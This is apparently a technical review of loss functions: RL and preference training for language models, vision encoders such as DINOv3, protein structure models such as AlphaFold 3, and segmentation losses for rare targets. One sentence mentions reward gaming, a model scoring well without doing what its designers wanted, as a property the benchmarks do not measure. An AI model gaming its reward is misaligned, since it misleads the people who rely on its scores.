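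Within ScaleRL, the choices that moved the ceiling were model size, solution length and batch size, not the loss formula. Scout reached 0.71, compared with 0.61 for the smaller model. Letting the smaller model write longer solutions raised its ceiling to 0.645, and so did updating on 2,048 solutions at a time instead of 768. The bigger batches also moved the midpoint from about 2,500 GPU-hours to 10,900, so they slowed learning but led to a better final result.

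### Estimating a ceiling from short runs

All of this depends on fitted ceilings, which are hard to estimate before a run levels off. The team excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run from the fit. By a rough count, that leaves fewer than 20 measurements for fitting three parameters in a first-round run. The baseline also became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours.

Other groups have also had difficulty estimating the ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses only the middle part of the curve because the ceiling could not be estimated well with the computation available. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a curve with a ceiling and one that keeps rising with the logarithm of computation both fit the observed training well. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports fitted ceilings as an extra measure alongside long runs, because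 the true ceilings cannot be observed.

The second round of ScaleRL tests is better evidence than the first because its runs were four times as long and the team checked each curve by fitting the first half and predicting the second half.

### A simple recipe for small models

By late 2025, teams training small reasoning models had added many techniques to reinforcement learning, such as multiple training stages, length penalties, and schedules that changed the settings during training. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) left out nearly all of them. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models in a single stage, with fixed settings, no KL penalty, and a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was right. The one refinement they kept was a higher upper limit on the probability ratio, as in DAPO.

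In experiments by He and colleagues, both models were trained with the same settings. The first went from 37.7% to 54.9% on average across nine mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.1% for ProRL-V2, which starts from the same model and uses nine training stages. The second went from 56.7% to 64.3%, compared with 63.8% for QuestA, which adds partial solutions to the problems as hints.

The paper also reports using half as much computation as these rivals. That figure assumes the rivals discarded half of the solutions they generated, because some methods drop problems on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Without that assumption, the simpler method used about as much computation as the first rival and about a sixth less than the second, and neither rival's added complexity produced better results.

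Two common additions made the first model worse. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the simple recipe reached 55%. The score levelled off at 50% with a penalty for solutions close to the length limit, and at 45% with both the penalty and a more lenient answer checker. The three runs separated only after about 2,000 steps, so the harm would not have shown up in a short trial.

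The length penalty seems to have stopped the model from exploring. The entropy of its token choices, a measure of how varied they are, settled at 0.5 to 0.6 with the penalty and 1.2 to 1.4 without it. The penalty was also largely unnecessary, since the average solution shrank from 7,000–8,000 tokens to 4,000–5,000 without it. The lenient checker's effect is harder to explain, because the checker was meant to reduce the number of correct answers marked wrong. He et al. suggest that a strict checker provides a more varied signal or forces the model to be precise, but they did not test either idea.

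These experiments are small. The exam has 30 problems, so five percentage points is one and a half problems, though the team averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. The study covers only mathematics and one model size, and the researchers can't tell which part of their recipe made it work. They expect added techniques may still help when rewards are noisier. Both starting models had already learned from solutions written by larger models, so much design had gone into the data before training with the simple recipe began.

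### Preference losses after equal tuning

Preference training has produced even more competing losses. Most descend from direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss comes from the usual reinforcement-learning objective, the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model (usually the starting one). As Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, show, the best possible model for that objective has a known form:

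$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability a model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $r$ is the reward. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. A standard model of preferences assumes that the chance of people preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so the prompt term cancels. What is left is the DPO loss:

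$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The better answer is $y_w$, the worse one is $y_l$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. At the start the model equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.22 with $\beta = 1$ but only to 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$. With a smaller $\beta$, the model therefore has to move much further from the reference to get a low loss.

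Many variants change one piece of this formula. IPO replaces the logarithm of $\sigma$ with a squared distance from a target gap. SimPO drops the reference model and adds a margin. ORPO scores an answer by its odds, which are the probability of writing it divided by the probability of not writing it. The original version of ORPO combined preference training and training on demonstrations in one loss.

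Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared DPO with seven related algorithms. They started every method from a model trained on demonstrations, gave every loss a $\beta$, and tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each method.

Much of the earlier disagreement came from differences in procedure. In its original form, ORPO won 14.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a length-corrected test in which a language model compares answers with those of a fixed reference model. After a separate stage of training on demonstrations, it won 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, adding a tuned $\beta$ to a loss called ASFT raised its win rate by 43 percentage points. After tuning, all eight methods had win rates between 87% and 93% on that task.

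One difference remained, between pairwise and pointwise methods. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, meaning that their loss depends only on the gap between the scores of the two answers. The other four are pointwise, meaning that they raise the better answer's score and lower the worse answer's score separately. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts where a language model also judges the answers, the pairwise methods had win rates of 19.0% to 21.5% with an 8-billion-parameter model, and the pointwise methods had win rates of 13.5% to 17.3%. If the distinction made no difference, all four pairwise methods would beat all four pointwise ones by chance once in 70 times. A second model family, Mistral, showed the same separation, but a 3-billion-parameter model gave mixed results.

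Gorbatovski and colleagues think that pointwise losses waste model capacity by continuing to adjust scores for pairs the model already ranks correctly. A pairwise loss doesn't reward raising both scores for a prompt by the same amount, because that leaves their order unchanged. On easy tasks the model has capacity to spare, and on very hard ones neither type of loss achieves much, so pairwise losses should have an advantage mainly at intermediate difficulty. The results fit this pattern, but the researchers chose the explanation after seeing the main results, although they added controlled experiments to test it.

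The tests used fixed sets of preference pairs, and the researchers caution that the conclusion may not hold when the model generates new answers during training. The researchers also didn't track how scores change as computation increases, so the comparison doesn't show whether pointwise methods have a lower ceiling or only learn more slowly. But tuning probably matters more than the choice among the four pairwise losses.

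### Training on demonstrations: how much the model already knows

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, found large gains from training on demonstrations with a loss even simpler than cross-entropy. They replaced $-\ln p$ with $-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. This is the stage of post-training where cross-entropy seems least likely to need replacing, since the task is again to predict given text.

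The two losses weight unlikely tokens differently. If the model assigns probability $p$ to the correct token, the gradient on that token's logit has size $1-p$ under cross-entropy and $p(1-p)$ under the alternative. These are 0.5 and 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, but 0.99 and 0.0099 at $p = 0.01$, so very unlikely tokens provide almost no training signal under the alternative.

Whether that helps depends on what the model learned in pretraining:

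| Task and model | Average probability of the training tokens beforehand | Score with $-\ln p$ | Score with $-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Medical questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | about 0.50 | 33.6% | 33.8% |
| Unfamiliar text puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.2% | 0.0% |

In mathematics, the model can already predict most of what the demonstrations contain, and Li and colleagues argue that the low-probability tokens are mostly noise. Their results support this: the mathematics score rose to 38.2% when they kept cross-entropy but skipped every token with a probability below 0.2. In the puzzles, nearly every correct token has a low probability, so the model learns almost nothing from a loss that ignores such tokens.

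On mathematics, the advantage of $-p$ grew as the models went from 3 to 32 billion parameters, which counts against the idea that scale makes the choice of loss unimportant. Larger models have more knowledge before post-training, so scale increased the difference between the two losses in this setting. However, this result doesn't support elaborate design, because both losses are very simple.

A newer study, *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), found that this result did not hold for long training solutions. Yu and colleagues trained models on three sets of worked mathematics solutions, averaging about 400, 1,300 and 9,000 tokens. The $-p$ loss did better than cross-entropy on the shortest set, but on the longest its performance dropped steeply while cross-entropy kept improving. The long solutions contain many passages where the writer doubts a step and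 tries something else. Yu and colleagues argue that the tokens that begin these passages are hard to predict but essential, so a model that fails to learn them loses track of the reasoning. Two of the models trained with $-p$ on the long solutions wrote more than 20,000 tokens per answer, compared with 13,000 to 14,000 after cross-entropy.

The comparison used the same training settings for both losses instead of tuning them for each, and the preference experiments show how misleading that can be. Still, both studies support the same mechanism. Ignoring surprising tokens helps when those tokens are noise but hurts when they contain what the model needs to learn, and telling which is the case requires some knowledge of the data.

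### Better scores from worse probabilities

Nearly all of these comparisons measure either correct answers in mathematics, medicine and coding or a judge's preference for one reply over another. They were not designed to test whether a loss makes a model more honest about its uncertainty, more likely to refuse a dangerous request, or more prone to reward gaming (scoring well without doing what the designers wanted). Two losses with the same ceiling on mathematics could differ in any of these ways.

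The $-p$ loss shows how a gain in accuracy can come with a loss of calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Suppose that "yes" is the correct answer to 80% of a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, and the model gives "yes" a probability $q$. Its average loss is

$$-0.8\,q - 0.2\,(1-q) \;=\; -0.2 - 0.6\,q$$

which is lowest at $q = 1$. Cross-entropy has its minimum at $q = 0.8$. With enough training, the $-p$ model becomes certain of an answer that is wrong one time in five.

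This would raise scores on many benchmarks. Yu and colleagues, for example, sample 16 answers from the model for each mathematics problem and report the average accuracy. Scored this way, the calibrated model in this example gets $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2$, or 68%, and the overconfident one gets 80%. But the calibrated model is more useful to a doctor who needs to know when to order a second test.

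## Image and protein models: losses removed and losses added back

A model's loss can keep falling while a property the loss doesn't measure stops improving or gets worse. Image and protein models show this more clearly than language models, because their outputs have several properties researchers can measure separately. An image model may have to name what is in a photograph and outline every object. A predicted protein needs the right overall shape and chemically possible bonds. Researchers in both fields have removed hand-designed loss terms in recent years, and some later had to put terms back.

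### Useful features in the wrong layer

A vision encoder is a network that turns an image into features, lists of numbers that other software uses for tasks such as finding objects or answering questions. For years, teams chose the pretraining loss to suit the task. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one loss can serve nearly all of these tasks, with a complication.

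Some image models learn from captioned images using a contrastive loss, which falls when the features of each image match those of its own caption better than those of the other captions in the batch. The comparison uses only a summary of the whole image, so if the caption is "a dog on a beach", the loss does little to directly train the model to record where the dog's ear ends.

The team, mostly at Meta, trained an encoder with 1.9 billion parameters on 5.4 billion captioned images and then on 22 million captioned videos. They froze it and tested the features from each layer on detecting objects, estimating depth, tracking and answering questions about images. The middle layers matched or nearly matched two leading specialised encoders, AIMv2 (trained by writing captions) and DINOv2 (trained on images alone). But on almost every task, performance dropped quickly towards the last layer, the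 one users would normally take features from.

Bolya and colleagues tested a series of smaller models to find out where the middle-layer features came from, adding one change to the training recipe each time. Together, the changes raised the best layer's object-detection score by almost 10 points. Two changes, a larger batch and a new optimiser with a higher learning rate, contributed nothing to this gain, although both help the model fit the contrastive loss and both improved classification. So past some point, fitting the loss better no longer produced better features for locating objects. The researchers suggest that the last layers act as a decoder, which condenses the features into the summary that the loss compares.

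Two further training steps made the features available at the network's output. One adapted the encoder to a language model. The other trained it to reproduce its own middle-layer features at the end of the network. For finer detail, this second step also trained it to reproduce the relations between image regions found by SAM 2, a model that outlines objects. The resulting version set a record on COCO, a standard test of object detection.

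The training stages resemble pretraining and post-training in language models. A simple loss taught the model most of what it needed, and designed objectives then made that knowledge usable. Even the first stage combined its contrastive loss with a small extra loss that keeps the features stable when parts of an image are hidden.

### Longer training made local features worse

DINOv3, another model from Meta, learns without captions. It divides each image into square patches and produces features for every patch and a summary of the whole image. Its training objective has three terms (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, *DINOv3*, 2025). The first trains the network to give matching summaries to different crops of an image. The second hides some patches and trains the network to predict their features. The third, with a weight of 0.1, spreads the features of different images apart. The targets for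 the first two terms come from a "teacher", a slowly moving average of the network's recent versions.

The team scaled this recipe to 7 billion parameters and a million training steps. Accuracy at classifying photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, rose throughout. Segmentation, assigning every pixel to a category, got worse after about 200,000 steps and fell below its early level. A model with 1.1 billion parameters also got worse at segmentation, though less so. Siméoni and colleagues report the problem in long runs of models with more than about 300 million parameters, so in this case extra scale made segmentation worse.

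At 200,000 steps, a patch's features mainly resembled those of nearby patches from the same object. By 600,000 steps, they also resembled those of many unrelated patches elsewhere in the image. Every patch's features had moved closer to the summary of the whole image, which made the patches hard to tell apart.

The objective included a patch-level term, but the researchers found that its balance with the image-level term was unstable and that the image-level term increasingly dominated. The patch targets probably contributed to the problem because they are features from the teacher, so the teacher and student can lose local detail together without raising the loss much.

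### The Gram loss

To repair the damage, the team added a fourth term after the millionth step. It compares the current network with a reference, which is a checkpoint saved early in the same run:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \left\lVert X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \right\rVert_F^2$$

Each row of $X_S$ holds the current features of one patch, scaled to length 1, and $X_G$ holds the reference's features for the same patches. Multiplying either matrix by its transpose gives its Gram matrix, whose entries are the similarities between all pairs of patches. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two Gram matrices.

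Suppose an image has only two patches, one showing a cat and one showing the wall behind it. In the reference, their features are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so their similarity is 0. After longer training, their features are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, so their similarity is 0.6. The difference of 0.6 appears twice in the matrix, once for cat and wall and once for wall and cat, so the loss is $0.6^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.72$. Training lowers the loss by moving the two patches' features apart again.

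If the current features are instead $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$, both have rotated by the same angle, so their similarity is still 0 and the Gram loss is 0. A loss that compared the features directly would be 1.6 for this harmless rotation and only 0.4 for the harmful drift in the first case. The Gram loss lets the network change its features as long as the similarities between patches stay the same.

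Scores on tasks that need local detail improved markedly within 10,000 steps, about 1% of the training so far. The team also tried feeding the reference images at twice the usual resolution and shrinking the resulting features, which makes them smoother.

| Reference for the Gram loss | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score (ADE20k) | Depth error (NYU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Gram loss | 88.2% | 50.3 | 0.307 |
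| Checkpoint at 200,000 steps | 88.0% | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| The same, at double resolution | 88.0% | 55.7 | 0.281 |

A reference from 100,000 steps worked equally well. One from a million steps did not, because its own patch features had already deteriorated.

ImageNet classification accuracy barely changed while segmentation got worse and after the Gram loss repaired it, so a team that tracked only classification would have missed both changes. The Gram loss uses no segmentation labels and no assumptions about what objects look like. But someone still had to measure segmentation separately, decide that it mattered, and pick a checkpoint from before the decline.

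The final model scored 55.9 on the same segmentation test. Siméoni and colleagues also tested the last-layer features of Perception Encoder, which scored 38.9 before the spatial alignment step and 49.3 after it. Web-DINO, an earlier attempt to scale the DINO recipe to 7 billion parameters, scored 42.7, while the much smaller DINOv2 scored 49.5. But Web-DINO's training data was not curated, so the missing Gram loss may not explain all of the difference.

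The choice of data also had large effects. The DINOv3 team started from 17 billion images posted on Instagram and selected about 1.7 billion for balanced coverage of visual concepts. They then added images similar to those in chosen data sets, along with several public data sets, including ImageNet. In short training runs with the same loss, accuracy on a collection of plant and animal species rose from 70.1% with the raw images to 87.0% with this mixture.

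### Which details the Gram loss preserves

Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* that the effect of the Gram loss depends on both model size and the choice of reference. They trained much smaller models on ImageNet alone. The two main ones were ViT-B and ViT-L, standard designs with about 86 million and 300 million parameters. One reference came from an ordinary run, and the other from a run without the patch-prediction term.

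In the smaller model, the score for tracking objects through a video rose from 55.5 to 57.6 with the ordinary reference and to 61.4 with the other reference, while segmentation hardly changed. In the larger model, the ordinary reference improved segmentation but made tracking worse, and the other reference had the opposite effect.

Weng and colleagues explain this by separating two kinds of local detail, correspondence and appearance. Correspondence is how well the features match a patch to the right region in another view of the image. Appearance is how much colour and texture a simple linear formula can recover from the features. The patch-prediction term harmed correspondence in the smaller models, cutting matching accuracy by about 17 percentage points at the ViT-B size. In the larger models, it slightly improved correspondence but made appearance harder to recover from the last layer.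 A reference model trained without the term retains whichever kind of detail the term harms at that size, and the Gram loss transfers some of that detail to the model being trained.

This explanation is still a hypothesis, and the largest model in the Gram experiments had less than a twentieth of DINOv3's parameters. But the results suggest that no single score fully measures local detail, so a model that has recovered its segmentation score may still lack something a tracking system needs.

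### An attempt to return to one principled loss

After the repair, the DINOv3 objective has four terms, a teacher and a reference checkpoint. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) try to replace this kind of objective with something simpler. Their model learns to predict the features of one view of an image from those of another, where views are crops or other altered versions. With this task alone, the network can make perfect predictions by giving every image the same features, which makes the features useless. Earlier methods avoid this collapse with teachers, rules about which part of the network to update, or other devices that need careful tuning.

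LeJEPA adds one term to its prediction loss, which pushes the features of the whole data set towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution, one that spreads equally in every direction. LeJEPA projects the features onto many random lines and compares the distribution along each line with a bell curve. Features that have collapsed to a single point fail this test on every line. One weight sets the balance between the prediction loss and the added term.

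Balestriero and LeCun give a mathematical reason for choosing this shape. If later users fit linear predictors to two features with variances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the random error in the fitted coefficients is proportional to $1/\lambda_1 + 1/\lambda_2$. If both variances are 1, the sum is 2. If they are 1.9 and 0.1, the total variance is the same but the sum is about 10.5, because the second feature varies too little for its coefficient to be estimated accurately. An equal spread is therefore the safest choice when the tasks are not known in advance. They extend the argument to two kinds of nonlinear predictor, for which the Gaussian is the unique best shape.

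LeJEPA reached 79% on ImageNet with a large network trained only on ImageNet images, and training remained stable at 1.8 billion parameters. DINOv3 reached 88% with a bigger model and far more data, so these figures don't show which objective is better. Balestriero and LeCun also report that the training loss closely tracks accuracy, which would let a team choose between models without labels.

That would be an advantage, but the accuracy is for classification, which kept improving in DINOv3 while segmentation got worse. A stronger test would measure segmentation and tracking throughout a long training run of a model with several billion parameters. The theory also assumes that the designer doesn't know which tasks matter. A team building a system to outline tumours, for example, does know, so it has less reason to treat every direction equally.

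### AlphaFold 3 drops the chemistry penalties

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind published in 2021, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. Its designers built a good deal of chemical knowledge into it by hand. The network described each amino acid by a rigid frame and a set of rotation angles, which limited the shapes it could produce. Its loss included carefully tuned penalties for structures that break the rules of chemistry.

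Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, removed the frames, the angles and the penalties, partly to make the model more general. AlphaFold 3 also handles DNA, RNA, drugs and other molecules, and hand-written rules for amino acids don't carry over to all of them. The new network predicts the coordinates of every atom directly. It learns by diffusion, which here means removing random noise added to the known positions of the atoms. The network has to learn bond lengths and angles to remove a little noise, and the overall arrangement to remove a lot.

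Diffusion also avoids a problem with averages. Suppose an atom sits at either $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and never in between. A model that gives one answer under squared error does best by predicting 0, which is chemically impossible. A diffusion model starts from a noisy position $y$ and predicts the average of the positions that could have led to it. With noise of standard deviation $s$, this average is

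$$\tanh(y/s^2)$$

For $y = 0.5$, the prediction is 0.06 when $s = 3$ and 1.00 to two decimals when $s = 0.3$. As the noise shrinks over many steps, the atom settles at one of the two possible positions. Abramson and colleagues say this is why AlphaFold 3 can do without the penalties. Each prediction has sharply defined local geometry, even when the network is unsure where part of a molecule goes.

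AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than specialised tools in all but one of the categories tested. Its designers changed the network and the training data as well as the loss, so comparing it with AlphaFold 2 doesn't show how much the new loss affected accuracy. AlphaFold 3 also learns to estimate its own errors, as AlphaFold 2 did, so diffusion is only part of its training objective.

### Wrong-handed molecules and overlapping atoms

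Many molecules exist in left- and right-handed forms that are mirror images, and the two can behave very differently in the body. AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts the wrong form, even though its input includes a reference structure with the correct handedness. In one test case, it predicted alpha-D-glucuronic acid, but the sugar in the experimental structure was the beta form, which differs at a single carbon atom.

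On PoseBusters, a test of predicting how small molecules bind to proteins, the team generated 25 predictions for each structure and used the one with the highest confidence score. They divided the score by 100 if the small molecule had the wrong handedness or overlapped with the protein, so a prediction without these errors would nearly always rank above one with them. The error rate for handedness was still 4.4%.

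This figure implies that the errors are systematic. If the 25 predictions went wrong independently, each would need an 88% chance of error for all 25 to fail 4.4% of the time. More likely, the model gets most molecules right and a few wrong almost every time. If so, generating more predictions would rarely fix those few.

Overlapping atoms are the other main fault. In the worst cases, whole chains lie on top of one another. Penalizing overlaps in the ranking makes them less common, and almost all the remaining ones are in very large complexes, with more than 2,000 amino acids and more than 100 units of DNA or RNA.

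Diffusion also introduced a fault that AlphaFold 2 did not have. AlphaFold 3 tended to generate plausible shapes for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. The team corrected this by adding structures predicted by an AlphaFold 2 system to the training data. That system represents these stretches as long, loose ribbons, and AlphaFold 3 learned to do the same.

When some abilities peaked early in training and then declined while others were still improving, Abramson and colleagues changed how often training drew on each data set. They think the model was overfitting to the smaller ones. They also stopped training early and kept the checkpoint with the best weighted average of many accuracy measures. The decline resembles the one in DINOv3, but this remedy did not add a loss term.

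### SimpleFold keeps one structural loss

AlphaFold 3 has a simpler loss than its predecessor but still uses a specialised network. In *SimpleFold*, Wang, Lu and colleagues at Apple (2025) replaced most of the network with the standard transformer blocks used in language models. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. During training, they mix the true structure $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_t = t x + (1-t)\epsilon$, where $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the true structure). The network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the structure, $x - \epsilon$.

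To this general loss the team added one term about structure:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{FM}} + \alpha(t)\,\ell_{\text{LDDT}}$$

The second term, which Wang and colleagues describe as similar to one in AlphaFold 3, compares the distances between nearby atoms in the predicted and true structures. Its weight $\alpha$ is 1 throughout pretraining. In the final training stage, which uses better data, the weight stays at 1 up to $t = 0.5$ and then rises steadily, reaching 3 at $t = 0.75$ and 5 at $t = 1$. The term therefore counts more in the last steps, when the fine details of the atoms' positions are being determined.

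A loss term based on distances between atoms cannot distinguish a molecule from its mirror image, because the distances are the same in both. The flow-matching loss compares positions, so it can distinguish them. But it rises very little when only one carbon atom has the wrong handedness, because few atoms are out of place.

The following scores are from CASP14, a set of difficult proteins. A score of 1 means a perfect match in overall shape.

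| Model | Training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Predicts one structure | 0.845 |
| AlphaFlow | AlphaFold 2, retrained with flow matching | 0.740 |
| ESMFold | Predicts one structure | 0.701 |
| ESMFlow | ESMFold, retrained with flow matching | 0.627 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | Flow matching and one structural term | 0.611 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | Flow matching and one structural term | 0.720 |

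SimpleFold improves with size but remains much less accurate than AlphaFold 2 on these proteins. The gap is much smaller on an easier test, where SimpleFold scores 0.837 and AlphaFold 2 scores 0.863. AlphaFold 2 searches for related proteins and uses them as evidence, whereas SimpleFold relies on a language model trained on protein sequences. That difference may affect accuracy as much as the loss does.

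The two retrained models give a cleaner comparison because each is compared with the model it was retrained from. Both scored lower after the switch to flow matching. Wang and colleagues point out that these tests usually accept only one correct structure, which favours models that give a single answer. Real proteins move, and when the team compared predicted flexibility with physical simulations, the correlation on one measure was 0.44 for SimpleFold, with no extra training, and 0.10 for AlphaFold 2. So the choice of loss affects whether a model learns one best structure or the range of shapes a protein can take.

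### Where the known rules went

The physical laws governing a protein are the same in every orientation. Earlier networks had this symmetry built in. SimpleFold leaves it out and instead rotates the training structures at random so that the network can learn the symmetry from examples. AlphaFold 3 also omits the built-in symmetry. Here, general training on enough examples has replaced a built-in rule, much as diffusion training took over the teaching of ordinary bond lengths and angles.

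SimpleFold's training data still partly reflects the chemistry penalties used in AlphaFold 2. Its largest model learned from about 9 million structures, of which only about 160,000 came from experiments. The other 98% were predictions by earlier models, including AlphaFold 2, that the team selected for their high confidence scores. SimpleFold's results therefore show that a team can now train a model without those penalties, but they don't show that the field could have reached this point without them.

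The rules on handedness and atom overlap moved out of training. A short program can check both exactly, so a designer can apply them when the model generates a structure. Abramson and colleagues did this by ranking finished predictions. They mention an alternative called guidance, which adjusts the atoms during generation. Boltz, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 3, includes this kind of guidance as an option.

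In a simple version of guidance, two atoms must be at least 3 units apart but are only 1 unit apart, and the penalty is the square of the shortfall. The penalty's slope pushes the atoms apart in proportion to the shortfall. If each atom moves by 0.1 times the slope, the shortfall shrinks from 2 to 1.2, then 0.72, then 0.43. The model keeps denoising between these moves, so the rest of the structure can adapt.

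Guidance can correct a molecule even when there is no good candidate for ranking to select. Handedness is harder to guide than overlap, because changing one form into its mirror image means moving the atoms around a carbon through a flat arrangement. This is easy while the structure is still mostly noise but difficult once the bonds have formed.

Both methods are penalties in the sense used earlier, because they can still output a structure that breaks a rule. AlphaFold 3's ranking returns a molecule with the wrong handedness when all 25 candidates have the wrong handedness. A designer who wanted a constraint could have the program return no structure in that case. Users would then never receive a prediction with the wrong handedness, but they would receive no prediction for a few molecules.

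## Average error and rare, costly errors

AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts molecules with the wrong handedness. These errors hardly affect its average accuracy, and a short program can find them. In medicine, weather forecasting and driving, rare errors can be the most harmful, and often no short program can detect them. Training on an average loss can then favour a more dangerous model over a safer one if its average error is lower.

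Suppose one case in 10,000 is of a rare type, and a failure on that type does 1,000 times as much harm as a failure on a common one.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on common cases | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Failures on rare cases | 50% | 1% |
| Average error | 1.005% | 1.100% |
| Expected cost per case | 0.060 | 0.012 |

For model X, the average error is $0.9999 \times 1.0\% + 0.0001 \times 50\%$, so the rare cases add only 0.005 percentage points. The expected cost is $0.9999 \times 0.01 + 0.0001 \times 0.5 \times 1{,}000$, and most of it comes from the rare cases. X has a lower average error than Y but five times the expected cost. Y is the better model whenever a rare failure costs more than about 20 times as much as a common one.

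An ordinary test would probably miss this. A random test set of 10,000 cases contains one rare case on average, and more than a third of such sets contain none. To see 100 rare cases, a tester would need about a million random cases or a way to search for rare ones.

Giving every rare case a weight of 1,000 makes the average loss match the expected cost, though rare cases still have only about 9% of the total weight. Collecting more rare cases also raises their weight, because frequency in the data acts as a weight, and it gives the model more varied examples to learn from. Collecting more data with the same mix of cases doesn't change their relative weight, but it may still help, because X and Y pose a dilemma only if no available model does well on both common and rare cases.

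A user can also keep the training the same and change how the model's predictions are used to make decisions. If missing a tumour is 1,000 times as harmful as an unnecessary scan, a doctor should order the scan whenever the probability of a tumour exceeds 1 in 1,001. This works only if the model's small probabilities are accurate.

### Small lesions in medical scans

A segmentation model outlines a lesion by estimating the probability that each pixel belongs to it. Plain cross-entropy averages the loss over all pixels, most of which show healthy tissue.

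In an image with a million pixels, a lesion might cover 100. A model that gives each of those pixels a 0.01 probability of being part of a lesion has missed it, and its loss on them adds up to about 460. If the model becomes slightly more confident about the healthy pixels, raising the probability that each is healthy from 0.999 to 0.9995, the total loss falls by about 500, which is more than it would fall if the model found the lesion.

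The usual alternative is the Dice loss, which measures overlap. *EAGLE* (2025), a model for outlining liver lesions, combines it with cross-entropy:

$$\ell_{\text{Dice}} = 1 - \frac{2\sum_i y_i\,p_i}{\sum_i y_i + \sum_i p_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for lesion pixels and 0 for the rest, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability. Missing the lesion completely gives a loss of 1, the worst possible value. Finding exactly half of it, with no false alarms, gives 0.33. Healthy pixels with a predicted probability of zero add nothing to either sum. *On the Optimal Combination of Cross-Entropy and Soft Dice Losses* (2022) describes this as an advantage when healthy pixels make up most of the image.

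How much the choice of loss matters depends on the target. For large targets, such as heart chambers and heart muscle, *IntelliCardiac* (2025) reports an average overlap of 92.2% with cross-entropy and 92.5% with the Dice loss. On a set of brain tumour images, *DGFI-Net* reports 80.3% with cross-entropy and 84.0% with Dice. The gap is much larger for thin pen strokes on a whiteboard. *A Boundary-Metric Evaluation Protocol for Whiteboard Stroke Segmentation Under Extreme Imbalance* (2026) found 44% with cross-entropy and 66% with the Tversky loss, a relative of Dice that lets the designer penalise missed pixels more than false alarms. But the Tversky loss reached only 42% in the brain tumour test, probably because training was unstable, so its whiteboard result is a poor guide to other tasks.

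Reweighting alone was not enough in a test on photographs of diseased crops. In *Pixel-Precise Explainable Stress Indexing* (2026), cross-entropy with extra weight on rare classes scored lowest for every network on one of the two data sets. With the Dice loss alone, three of the networks ended up labelling nearly every pixel healthy. All the networks trained stably with a combination of weighted cross-entropy, Dice and a third overlap loss.

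More data can reduce the advantage of a better loss. *Multiplicative Loss for Enhancing Semantic Segmentation in Medical and Cellular Images* (2025) gives results for U-Net, a standard segmentation network, trained on all of a data set and on one eighth of it:

| Training data | Loss | Average score, five classes | Hardest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Cross-entropy | 68.2 | 33.8 |
| All | Dice and cross-entropy | 69.3 | 39.6 |
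| One eighth | Cross-entropy | 54.5 | 4.3 |
| One eighth | Dice and cross-entropy | 58.7 | 25.4 |

The combined loss raised the score on the hardest class by 21 points with one eighth of the data and by 6 points with all of it. At both data sizes, nearly all the improvement in the average came from that class. On the full data, the average rose by only one point, so someone who saw only that figure might reasonably conclude that the loss didn't matter. Having eight times the data helped more than changing the loss, since plain cross-entropy on the full data beat the combined loss on one eighth of it.

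### A different threshold instead of a different loss

Some of the advantage of Dice may come from the threshold people apply to the model's probabilities. Suppose 40 pixels in a group of 100 belong to a lesion, and nothing in the image shows which 40. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives each pixel a probability of 0.4. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the model marks no pixels, and the overlap score is zero. The Dice loss is lowest when the model gives all 100 pixels a probability of 1, for a score of $2 \times 40/(100+40)$, or 0.57. But with a threshold of 0.3, the cross-entropy model would mark the same 100 pixels.

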